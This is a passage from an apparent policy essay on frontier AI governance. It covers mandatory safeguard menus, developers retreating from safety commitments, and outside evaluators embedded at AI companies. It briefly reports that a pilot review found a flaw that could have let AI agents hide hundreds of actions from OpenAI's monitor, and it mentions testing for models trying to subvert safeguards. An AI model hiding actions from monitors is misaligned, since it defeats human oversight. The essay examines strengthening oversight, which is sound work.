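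Critics of a menu could point out that there are only a handful of frontier developers. Writing a precise rule is worthwhile when thousands of people use it, as with swimming pools, but a regulator could examine ten companies individually. This is a good argument against spending years on an elaborate points system, but a weaker one against a list of eight items, which would take less work to write. The small number of companies also makes it practical to test each safeguard properly.

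Developers might also do no more than the minimum. American hospitals that had to choose at least one public health item mostly chose exactly one. A developer that now uses seven safeguards might cut back to four if the law requires only four. Keeping an enforceable general duty to manage risk alongside the minimum would reduce this danger, although a busy regulator may still treat meeting the minimum as proof that a company has done enough.

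The main argument for a minimum is that competition will push developers to spend too little on safety, as Schuett and colleagues expect, and that voluntary promises are easy to change. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* asserts that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a disputed example from May 2025. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards before a model reached the third. When Claude Opus 4 became its first third-level model, the policy gave capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised in 2024 how its levels work.

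A company may have good reasons to revise its safety policy when it learns more. But it decides this alone, and it may be tempted to drop safeguards when rivals are about to release something better. A legal minimum removes that temptation but also prevents justified changes, so it should cover only measures that a company would hardly ever have a good reason to drop. Securing the weights of a model on private servers clearly qualifies, but customer vetting doesn't, because a developer with very good filters may not need it.

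A common list would also make companies easier to compare. For *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had to read twelve companies' policies to find their shared features. If every company reported against the same four groups, an outsider could see at once which ones had no weight security. But two companies can both report "filters" even if one company's take ten minutes to defeat and the other's take ten hours. Comparing how well the filters work would mean running the same tests on both, which a regulator could require even without setting a minimum number of safeguards.

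### Could evaluators inside the companies do the checking?

Someone other than the developer has to check that a safeguard works. From July to August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

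This is good evidence that outsiders can check safeguards in use as well as the documents describing them. A reviewer who read only a description of the monitor could easily have missed such a flaw. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

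Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced longer arrangements. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may challenge the redactions in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish.

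OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at the company for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will test four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its safeguards. Testing that claim is very close to a proof of effect for monitoring.

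OpenAI's terms for assessors are tighter than Anthropic's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Mowshowitz quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish something it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

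These limits make it harder to discover where staff depart from written procedures, which often comes out in casual conversation. The assessments also cover only part of the invented list. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they focus on how OpenAI trains, tests and monitors its models. None covers customer vetting or protecting weights from theft.

Embedded evaluators could become the inspectors for a menu rule, but a law would have to change their position, because companies currently choose them and agree on what they may examine. An inspector would need a scope set by the rule, the right to arrive unannounced, and the right to test a repair. ARI would start with government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks, and private evaluators could join later. Eventually each developer would choose one evaluator for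 each kind of risk, and the government would assign another. Only the government would decide whether a developer's framework was good enough.

Inspections needn't require many people. The pilot at OpenAI took two people three weeks for one safeguard. If ten developers each had four required safeguards and released three major models a year, checking every safeguard for each release would mean 120 checks a year. That is 720 person-weeks of work, or full-time work for about 16 people. Recruiting them would be harder, because developers would also want to hire anyone who can break a frontier developer's monitoring system in three weeks.
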